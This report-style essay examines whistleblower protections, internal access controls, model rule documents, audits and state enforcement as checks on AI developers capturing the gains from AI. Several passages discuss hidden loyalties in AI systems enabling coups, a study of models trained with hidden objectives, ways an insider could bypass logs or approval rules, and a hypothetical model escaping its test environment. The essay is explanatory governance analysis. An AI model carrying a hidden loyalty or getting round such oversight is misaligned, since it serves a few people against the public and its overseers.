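Under SB 53 (text on FindLaw), an employee who sues must show that their report probably contributed to the reprisal. The company must then meet a higher standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can stop the reprisal while the case continues, and must consider whether allowing it to continue would deter other employees from reporting.

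The fines for retaliating against whistleblowers under California's SB 53 are trivial compared with OpenAI's revenue. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the maximum at $10,000, which OpenAI took in about every eight seconds in the third quarter of 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) instead lists penalties of up to $1 million, or about 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue. A lawsuit by the employee is probably a stronger deterrent, although Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* warns that the law is ambiguous about which damages a court may award.

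The federal bill would award employees double their lost pay, but salary is often the smaller part of what an AI researcher can lose. Someone earning $400,000 a year who won a case after two years out of work would get $1.6 million plus interest, but might have forfeited unvested shares worth several times as much. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want it to cover equity explicitly, because courts have not settled whether employees can recover unvested shares. They also propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, or up to $400 million for a company with revenue of $40 billion.

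The bill would also only partly solve the problem of OpenAI's exit agreements. It would stop a company from enforcing a secrecy agreement against someone who had already made a protected disclosure, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues had to decide whether to sign before they had disclosed anything. Gitau and colleagues therefore recommend copying the SEC's rule, so that companies could not use such agreements to discourage reports.

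### The federal bill's prospects

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to speed up the 2025 bill through unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. The original bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

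Congress had not passed the defence bill by late November. If it passes neither measure before the new Congress begins in January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect California's existing protections. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill would replace state laws on frontier safety with federal rules, according to the office of its co-author Lori Trahan. Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective.

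### Reporting a hidden danger

California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risk only if they are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". If an engineer discovers that a new model can break out of its test environment and managers ignore the warning, the engineer's job determines whether the law protects a report to the attorney general. The definition could cover only a small safety team or, because the incidents include theft of a model, everyone who works on information security. Courts may have to decide. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualified. Contractors are generally not covered, though they often do safety testing.

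The danger must also be large enough to meet the definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, which requires a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A near-certain loss of $900 million would not qualify, nor would a model likely to cause hundreds of deaths one at a time. A modest chance of a $2 billion loss might qualify, but the engineer would have to judge the probability and the damage before knowing whether the law would protect a report. New York already protects people who report a significant danger to even one person.

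If the engineer doesn't qualify, they may be able to report the problem another way. A large developer breaks SB 53 if it makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risks or how it manages them, and any employee may report a breach of law. An engineer who can't safely report the flaw could therefore report that the company has publicly described a safeguard that doesn't exist. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* draws the same distinction.

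The definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but not attacks that a person directs, so it would not cover a founder who used a model to hack and sabotage competitors. Hacking is a crime, though, so any employee could report it under the general law. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so an employee who thought officials were using a model to entrench themselves could not rely on it unless the officials had broken the law.

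An engineer in Europe could report the escape risk if ignoring it breached the AI Act, which requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The engineer could also go public if the authorities failed to act or the danger was imminent. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even in those cases. US securities law would help only if the company had misled investors about the danger.

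The federal bill would protect the engineer more clearly than SB 53, because it covers any substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. But it applies only if the company has also failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger. If the managers had opened an inquiry and let it stall, the company could argue that it had responded and that the engineer had no protection. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete those words, which have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They also note that the bill may leave out researchers at independent organisations who test a developer's models, because they are neither its employees nor its contractors.

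### Reporting a false statement to shareholders

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the accounting fraud at Enron, protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is fraud on shareholders. This could cover an employee who reports that a listed developer told shareholders an independent committee reviews every model before release, when the committee has never met. In California, the general whistleblower law would also protect a report to the SEC. If the false statement concerned catastrophic risk, it might also break the state's SB 53.

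A vaguer statement would be much harder to challenge, because American courts often treat broad claims about acting for the good of humanity as too general for an investor to rely on. Securities law is also difficult to use against private capture because it exists to protect investors, who may profit from the deception. If executives told shareholders that the company would give 5% of its shares to the public but secretly planned to keep them, the shareholders would be richer than they thought. The statement would still be false, and some investors might care about the damage to the company's reputation. But a whistleblower could more easily argue that the company had defrauded shareholders if it had hidden a loss.

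A lawsuit against Meta shows how long a whistleblower's retaliation claim can take to get past its early stages. WhatsApp's former head of cybersecurity says that Meta retaliated after he accused it of misleading investors about its privacy programme. On 27 November 2026, a federal judge ruled that Meta and three executives must face the claim (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*). Only the third amended complaint persuaded the judge that the executives plausibly knew of his reports or suspected them. The ruling does not decide whether Meta retaliated.

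### Reporting a lawful decision to keep the gains

Suppose a developer's board decides to double the price of its best model, lobby against a tax on AI profits and give the founders' favourite charities first use of every new system. An employee thinks this betrays the company's mission and gives the minutes to a newspaper. The laws in the table would probably not protect the employee. The board has not broken the law, endangered anyone's health or told investors anything false, and the EU's AI Act does not regulate who keeps a company's profits. The company could dismiss the employee and sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

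The federal bill would not change this. As the National Whistleblower Center explains, traditional protections often focus on illegal conduct, while the bill also covers dangers that are lawful. But those dangers must threaten public safety, public health or national security. An employee could argue that giving a few people control over powerful AI threatens national security, but it would be difficult to show that a price rise, or even a founder's privileged access, was a "specific" danger of that kind.

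Whistleblowing has a serious limit as a safeguard because the law mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and most private capture is lawful. Whether an employee can safely report a broken promise depends largely on the promise's legal form. Diverting the OpenAI Foundation's charitable assets to investors would break the law, and an employee in California would be protected in reporting it to the attorney general. An Anthropic founder who withdrew a revocable pledge would break no law, so an employee would have no violation to report. A company that ignored a windfall clause would breach a contract but would not normally violate a statute, so an employee who revealed it might be unprotected.

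### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's employees gained whistleblower protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that Sarbanes-Oxley may cover staff of publicly traded AI companies if their reports concern securities fraud, fraud on shareholders or breaches of SEC rules. A listed company must also publish regular, detailed accounts of its finances and risks, which gives employees many more statements to compare with what they see at work. Its directors must give staff a way to complain anonymously about its accounting.

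OpenAI is still private, but its employees already have some of these rights. Fraud in private share sales is also illegal, and federal law protects employees of private companies who report it to the SEC. If OpenAI lists in 2027, Sarbanes-Oxley will also protect reports its employees make to a supervisor.

Early cases under Sarbanes-Oxley show the risk of relying on whistleblower protection laws. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress closed that gap in 2010, which matters at xAI because its parent company, SpaceX, is listed.

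A stock exchange listing also weakens one of the threats that OpenAI used, because employees can usually sell vested shares on the exchange without waiting for a sale that the company controls. They can still lose unvested shares if the company dismisses them, so some pressure to stay quiet remains.

A company can also make private capture harder to report by disclosing it. Anthropic's prospectus discloses that the founders can revoke their pledges, so a founder who kept the money would not make the prospectus false. A stock market listing therefore does little to protect employees who expose a plan that investors already know about, although it does protect those who expose lies to investors.

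### Retaliation claims since 2025

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said that her departure was unrelated to those objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the dispute shows how difficult retaliation is to prove. Even if she proved it, she would have a hard case under SB 53, because a threat to children's safety may not meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

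A former engineer at xAI sued the company in a California court in June 2026. He alleges that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he now runs an AI safety think tank.

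None of these claims is about who should keep the profits from AI. This is only weak evidence that employees are unconcerned about the issue, because people who know the law won't protect them have little reason to sue.

Whistleblowers with safety concerns do have an official to report to who is willing to act. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for failing to keep its models secure, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*. The Institute for Law & AI had doubted whether his office had a clear mandate to intervene over a catastrophic risk if no company had broken the law. Bonta accuses OpenAI of wrongdoing, so the lawsuit does not settle that question, but it makes warning his office seem more worthwhile.

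### Companies' own reporting channels

In October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI published a policy on how employees can raise concerns, including through an anonymous hotline. In a policy issued the same month, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, graded seven developers in July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. Without the full text, recruits and outsiders can't tell who investigates a complaint or what happens if it concerns the chief executive.

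SB 53 now requires large developers to have an internal channel for anonymous reports, but not to publish their whistleblowing policies. The developer must give the employee who made a report monthly updates, and must share reports each quarter with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. Such reports might have warned OpenAI's directors about the launch of ChatGPT, but only if an employee had seen the launch as a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53.

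If only a small safety team can use a company's anonymous reporting channel, managers can often guess who wrote a report, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them from finding out. Employees can use the channel in good faith, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" to believe what they report. The Institute for Law & AI also worries that employees will distrust a channel run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

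The law's list of recipients does not fit the unusual structures of OpenAI and Anthropic. The law might not protect an Anthropic employee who warned the Long-Term Benefit Trust about a catastrophic risk, because the trustees are neither public officials nor the employee's managers. The same problem could arise for an OpenAI employee who warned Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano, the two Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board. Both companies could solve it by promising in employment contracts that staff may tell these people about any decision that seems to conflict with the mission, even a lawful one. The information would remain confidential, so the companies could not easily object that the promise would expose their trade secrets.

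## Controls on who can use the most capable systems

Access controls limit who inside a developer can use its strongest model and record what those people do with it. Without such limits, the people in charge can gain money or power from a model that the company never sells. These controls work earlier than whistleblowing, which can happen only after somebody has noticed a problem.

### What a developer can gain without selling the model

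Trading is the simplest example. The hedge fund Renaissance Technologies keeps its most successful fund, Medallion, almost entirely for its own staff, and a developer could similarly keep a model for itself. If the model's trades earned an extra 5% a year on $10 billion, the developer would make an extra $500 million a year without needing any customers. It could also bet against firms whose products its next model will replace. An employee who secretly did this with their own money would probably break the law, but a company that trades on its own research generally does not.

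A private model could also find security flaws before anyone else does. Willison (2026) notes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that Anthropic spent $100,000 having its Mythos Preview model search for weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic announced its findings, but a company that kept such a discovery secret might be able to read other people's messages. A founder could also lend the model to one political candidate, who would then have better strategic advice and speeches than any opponent could buy.

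The largest gain may come from using the model to build its successor. Suppose two developers are equally advanced, and one has an unreleased model that makes its research 50% faster. That developer does nine months' work in six months, which puts it three months ahead. If the next model speeds up research even more, the lead keeps growing.

Keeping a model private is expensive, though. OpenAI, which is still making heavy losses, can't easily afford to keep its best product off the market while competitors sell theirs. A developer is more likely to use each model privately for some months and then release it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is delaying a release for safety or for its own advantage, and it may have both motives.

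### OpenAI's unpublished mathematics

OpenAI's mathematical results of autumn 2026 show how much choice a developer has over what an unreleased model produces. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026), OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled a roughly 90-year-old question about the equations of fluid motion.

According to Willison (2026), Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had a breakthrough on 15 August after almost a year of work on the problem. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two famous problems. Its model had a solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI started the first agents. Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He says OpenAI did not answer that question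 but told him that the model did not look up user data. Nobody has shown that OpenAI used the drafts. Even if it did not, a company with a better private model needed only a rumour that the problem was solvable to catch up within days with people using public models.

Later that month OpenAI claimed that its model had solved more than 100 open problems, but did not say which ones or when it would publish the solutions, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts that it had picked as significant from the model's work on about 4,000 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

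Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to publish results promptly and to disclose the model, prompts and computing they used. OpenAI followed only some of this advice. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, it released neither the prompts nor the computing time for each problem. It also had no release date for the model, so outsiders could check the proofs but not OpenAI's claims about how the model found them.

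On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and published two of them. It withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before it is released, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

Checking proofs before publishing them is reasonable. The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). There is no evidence that OpenAI profited from holding results back, beyond the publicity. But OpenAI decided what to publish and when, and the advisory group could only make recommendations. In pure mathematics, other researchers mostly lose time and credit when results are held back. The harm could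 be much greater in lattice cryptography, where OpenAI has also reported new results, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). New encryption standards rely on lattice problems to resist quantum computers, so anyone who secretly learned to solve those problems could read a great deal of private communication.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

The most extreme form of private capture is a coup. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove the main obstacle to seizing power, which is the need for many people to cooperate. For example, a president who orders the army to close parliament needs soldiers to obey, and some may refuse.

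If AI systems replaced many of those soldiers and officials, a head of state could insist that the systems be loyal to him personally. He could do this openly, for example through a law that put military AI under his direct command. A hidden loyalty, which is a concealed disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group against its stated rules, would be harder to notice. A government might buy systems with such a loyalty believing it controlled them, when in a crisis they would obey the chief executive of the company that made them.

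Davidson and his colleagues' third concern is exclusive access, where only a few executives or officials have superhuman AI help with strategy, persuasion, weapons development and hacking. Their summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *AI-enabled coups*, adds that this group could use that help to find legal weaknesses in a constitution's safeguards. Exclusive access could also worsen the other two dangers, because a leader could ask the model which military systems would support a coup, and a chief executive could use it to create hidden loyalties that nobody else could detect.

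Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest models with several parties. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's systems, a hidden loyalty in one company's systems would not give plotters control of the whole army. Control of a third might still be dangerous, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

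Davidson put the likelihood of such a coup at 10% over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. That is about 0.35% a year if the risk is constant. The estimate is a judgment, since nobody has attempted a coup of this kind.

The risk may be lower for several reasons. Armed forces would have to hand decisive functions to AI, and officers have strong reasons to keep people in command and to test whatever they buy. A hidden loyalty would have to survive those tests and later retraining, and the engineers who knew about it would have to keep quiet. Exclusive access also requires one developer to be well ahead, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are currently close competitors. These obstacles would all weaken if AI took over most AI research, because fewer people would see how a developer built its models and one company could pull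 ahead faster.

The remedies have risks too. More government oversight could give a president enough influence over developers to stage a coup. Davidson also discussed the downsides of AI that is loyal to the law in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). A regime that controls the legislature can make repression legal, and police systems that never disobey the law would then enforce it without the reluctance that human officers sometimes show.

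A developer can capture the gains from advanced AI without a coup, for example by keeping its best model for trading. This breaks no rule against seizing power, so safeguards against coups may not prevent it. Controls on access inside the company could help prevent both private capture and coups.

### Approval by several people

A developer can require two or more people to approve a sensitive use of a model, such as running it without its usual restrictions or copying it to another computer. Banks do this with large transfers. The rule prevents anyone, including the chief executive, from acting alone.

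Requiring several people to approve a request is a stronger safeguard if they decide independently. If three approvers each had a 10% chance of agreeing to an improper request, and they decided independently, all three would agree only once in a thousand times. If the founder hires them, sets their pay and can dismiss them, they may well all give the same answer, and the chance that all three agree could be closer to 10%. Automation could make this worse by leaving only a handful of employees whose cooperation the company needs.

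If a company requires more than one person to approve sensitive uses of its most capable systems, whoever administers its computers can usually turn that requirement off, and a chief executive can tell them to. A developer could prevent this by requiring one of the approvals to come from someone outside the management, such as a person chosen by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or by the OpenAI Foundation. The software would have to refuse requests without that person's approval, since a written policy alone would not stop anyone. Outside approval would be too slow for everyday research, so the company would still have to decide which uses are sensitive, and a founder could try to influence that decision.

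### Logs that leaders cannot edit

A usage log records who used a model, when and for what. It may deter people who expect somebody to read it, and investigators can use it as evidence, but it doesn't block misuse.

Engineers can make tampering with a log visible. Each new entry includes a short code calculated from the entries before it, so if someone later deletes or changes an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. The company regularly sends the latest code to an outside organisation, which can then detect a rewritten log without seeing the trade secrets in it. The administrators can still stop the logging, but the outside organisation would notice that the codes had stopped arriving.

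Someone could avoid the log by running a copy of the model on computers that don't keep one. To catch this, an auditor could compare the log with the company's total computing use. If the chips did 100 units of work and the log accounted for 90, the company would have to explain the other ten. The log would also be too long for people to read in full. The company might have an AI system read it, but a system with a hidden loyalty could ignore the entries that mattered.

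### Rules that a model follows against its maker

A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests no matter who makes them. OpenAI publishes rules for its models in the *Model Spec* (2025), and Anthropic does so in *Claude's Constitution*. The table compares the parts most relevant to private capture.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution for Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrating power | OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models to erode participation in civic processes. The promise does not mention OpenAI's own power. | Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic |
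| The maker's profits | A model must not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal | Claude should give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it advises people |
| Models covered | The models OpenAI releases to the public should comply | General-access Claude models, but not some specialised ones |
| Who approves changes | Staff from several departments at OpenAI | Not stated |

Anthropic's rule is stronger as written. *Claude's Constitution* compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and adds, "This is true even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." This addresses Davidson's worry, because if AI systems replace the people whose refusal used to stop a coup, the systems need to be able to refuse as well. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold the person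 to account, and whether the person is acting openly.

The rule covers lawful private gain much less well. If Anthropic's board openly approved a trading business, Claude would have little reason to consider it illegitimate, however much the shareholders earned. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, points out that the constitution does not govern the version of Claude that Anthropic supplies to the military, where a refusal might matter most.

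OpenAI has a principled reason for its approach. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that models should follow a chain of command and not pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. If OpenAI trained them to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. This is a fair objection to giving a model broad discretion, but a weaker one to a narrow rule against helping OpenAI seize power. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, a post by the OpenAI alignment researcher Boaz Barak, asked what the downside of adding such language would be. Barak welcomed Anthropic's attention to the danger but thought that preventing it would ultimately depend more on human decisions than on how models behave.

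On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in practice, with the red lines unchanged. Sam Altman has also published principles in which he argues for distributing the power of AI broadly instead of letting a few companies capture it, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI’s Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore*. Those principles describe the company's goals and do not cover what a model should do if Altman himself asks for help gaining power.

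Models have become better at following their makers' rules. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* describes a test in which an automated auditor put models in situations designed to make them break the rules. Claude Sonnet 4 broke Anthropic's rules in 15.0% of cases, and the later Sonnet 4.6 did so in 2.0%. The rate for OpenAI's models fell from 11.7% with GPT-4o to 3.6% with GPT-5.2. These rates cover all the rules together, so they don't measure how often a model would help its maker seize power. An insider could also try many times. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 64%.

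The developer can switch this control off more easily than anyone else can, by changing the rules or training a version without them. OpenAI says in the *Model Spec* that "rail free" models are useful for safety testing, which is true, but a founder with access to one would not meet any refusals. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz accepts that it is too early to make Anthropic's document hard to amend, and notes that Anthropic does not say who has to approve a change. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as a training tool and not a source of legal liability. A published rule therefore helps against private capture mainly if the company also commits to applying it to internal models and somebody outside can check that it does.

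### Outside audits

An outside auditor could check whether the approval rule works, the logs are complete, and the model that executives use follows the published rules. Finding a hidden loyalty in the model is much harder, because it may affect the model's behaviour only in rare circumstances.

Anthropic tested whether auditors could find something comparable. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the team that could only converse with the model failed. The result is encouraging about what auditors can do with full access, but the teams knew there was something to find. An auditor who finds nothing can't rule out a hidden objective, especially if a more capable model helped to hide it.

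The company can normally dismiss its auditor or limit what the auditor sees. An auditor who depends on the company for repeat business also has a reason to be lenient, as accounting firms have sometimes been. Both problems would be smaller if a regulator chose the auditor and the company paid the bill.

### Access for rival parties

Several parties with the same model can check one another. If a president's lawyers use a powerful model to look for loopholes in election law, the opposition and the courts can use it to find the same loopholes and prepare a response. Competing traders with equal access would also eliminate most of the profit from using the model to trade, because prices would adjust before any one of them could gain much.

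Sharing a model that can help with cyberattacks is risky because each additional user might misuse it or let it be stolen. A developer could share such a model only for defensive work, or only with a few institutions that have opposing interests, such as both main parties in a legislature. With the second option, the developer would still hold power because it would choose the institutions.

Ordinary commercial release already provides much of this protection, but after a delay. If the public version is always six months behind the one inside the company, rivals who rely on it never catch up. The developer can also withhold the next model entirely, unless a contract or law requires it to share.

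### The outside checks of 2026

Developers accepted more outside scrutiny in 2026, most of it voluntary. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators might learn about a model that executives are already using privately, which a committee that reviews releases might miss. But a chief executive's promise gives them no legal right to stay. They would be far more independent if a contract guaranteed them access to usage logs and let them warn a regulator without the company's permission.

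On 29 September, Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. He also said he would name the person to oversee it. That appointee might restrain a founder who acted alone, but would be a poor check on a developer that was helping the president.

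An audit required by law, as in Illinois, has more force because a developer can't lawfully cancel it. How well it protects against private capture depends on what the auditor has to examine. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its safety policy would catch a skipped test, but would have no reason to object to a secret trading operation that the policy never mentions.

California's SB 53 is unusual because it directly covers models that a company uses only internally. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The summaries are confidential, so the public can't learn from them what a developer is doing with an unreleased model.

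The law requires developers to report catastrophic risks, but not who benefits from their models. A developer could report every such risk on time without disclosing that it had used a model to earn billions from trading or had lent it to a favoured politician. California could also ask developers to report who uses each unreleased model and for what purpose, and an auditor could check these reports against the logs. This would not prohibit any use, but it would make private use harder to hide from the state.

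## Who can enforce a company's mission

A company's stated purpose protects the public only if someone outside the company can go to court when the company ignores it. OpenAI's stated purpose is to benefit all of humanity, but very few people can sue to enforce it. The law leaves enforcement mainly to state attorneys general, who supervise charities, and to shareholders, who can challenge how a public benefit corporation (PBC) balances profit against its purpose. Occasionally a donor can sue too. Two attorneys general and one donor, Elon Musk, have tested these powers on OpenAI since 2024.

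### Why charitable assets stay charitable

A charity receives donations and tax exemptions on the understanding that it will use its assets for its purpose. It can sell a hospital worth $500 million to a company, but it must get a fair price and spend the money on the same purpose. If it sold the hospital to its own directors for $100 million, the directors would have taken $400 million from the public.

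In December 2024 a California deputy attorney general cited clauses in OpenAI's founding documents under which its assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", according to CalMatters' *California is investigating OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company* (2025). Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, also blocks one obvious way around this restriction. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* prohibits a nonprofit that has no shares from merging with a public benefit corporation.

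A charity has no shareholders to complain when its directors give assets away, and courts don't want to let everyone who dislikes a charity sue it. States therefore rely on their attorneys general to enforce a charity's mission. According to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), California's attorney general has "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts, including out-of-state charities that operate or hold assets in the state. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice.

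People other than the attorney general can sometimes sue. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), California's Supreme Court let a minority of a college's trustees sue the majority for abandoning its purpose. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who sit only on the OpenAI Foundation's board, might be able to do the same, although Delaware law could complicate their case. A donor may be able to sue over a gift that came with conditions. A private person can also ask the attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name, as a "relator".

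If a charity's directors break the rules, a court can block a sale, make them repay what they took, or remove them. It can also close the charity and give its assets to another one. Public Citizen's *California AG Must Investigate OpenAI's Non-Profit Status* argued that California would have to seek this outcome if the nonprofit was putting profit before its purpose. The federal tax authority can also revoke a charity's tax exemption, but that returns nothing to the public.

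### California's health insurers

California had dealt with a similar problem in the 1990s, when some of its nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. Health Net's conversion in 1992 provided about $300 million for a new charity, the California Wellness Foundation.

In 1993, Blue Cross of California tried to avoid a formal conversion by moving most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and selling about a fifth of the shares to the public. It argued that it didn't owe the public a payment because the nonprofit still existed and controlled WellPoint. Consumer groups and legislators disagreed, and the state department that then regulated health plans pressed for the full value. In 1996, about $3 billion went to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

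The case shows that a state can recover a very large sum even after the business has moved into a company with outside shareholders. The foundations received money to spend on health, but no lasting control over how the insurer treated its customers. That settlement was reasonable for an insurer, but it would be less adequate for an AI developer, because the public might care as much about who controls the technology as about the money.

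### How two states changed OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's first restructuring plan resembled the insurers' conversions. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and give money to health care, education and science. The nonprofit would own shares in the company but no longer control it.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun her review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan came out. She hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis as financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked OpenAI in December what its assets were worth and how it intended to transfer them. Meta, a competitor, urged Bonta to stop the conversion, warning that other start-ups would use a nonprofit's tax advantages until they were ready to make money.

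In April 2025 more than 50 California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups petitioned the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. They accused OpenAI of handing AI's profits and control over the technology to "a handful of corporate investors and high-level employees", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025). Former OpenAI employees had petitioned both California and Delaware, Fortune (2025) reported. On 5 May OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Negotiations over the details continued until late October, when both states decided not to object. The review took just over a year.

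The attorneys general could have asked a court to block the restructuring, and even a delay might have hurt OpenAI almost as much as a defeat. According to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, the Japanese investor SoftBank could take back $10 billion of its $30 billion investment if OpenAI did not complete the restructuring by the end of 2025. A lawsuit could easily have lasted past that deadline. OpenAI's lawyers also told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the company's unusual governance.

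California also had an economic stake in OpenAI. Its agreement with the company, the MOU, mentions jobs and tax revenue, and commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in the state, subject to the boards' legal duties. None of this has much to do with protecting a charity. In the year to August 2026, California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. An elected official may hesitate to drive away companies that contribute so much to the state's budget.

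Critics dispute how much the states achieved. SoftBank's finance chief said of the May plan that "nothing has really changed" from his company's perspective. Not For Private Gain called the final result contrary to OpenAI's mission but a substantial improvement on the first proposal. The second judgment carries more weight because it took account of the powers over safety that the states had secured by October. The nonprofit's stake also grew from a reported $30 billion in January 2025 to $130 billion, partly because OpenAI's value rose and partly because the stake increased from somewhere between 9% and 19% of the company to 26%.

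The final terms also preserved the states' role. Under the first plan, the charity would have held a minority stake in a company it didn't control, so the attorneys general could have done little if the company ignored its mission. They can now act if the Foundation's directors neglect their duty, for example by keeping company directors who undermine the mission. Not For Private Gain points out that this authority is narrower than the states had when the nonprofit managed the whole business. But the states now have regular meetings and can enforce specific promises, which may lead them to supervise OpenAI more actively.

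### How the states could enforce the agreement

If the Foundation gave up its power to appoint the company's directors and didn't tell California, the attorney general could take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where both sides have agreed to settle disputes under the MOU. OpenAI can't cancel the agreement on its own, because ending it requires both parties' written consent.

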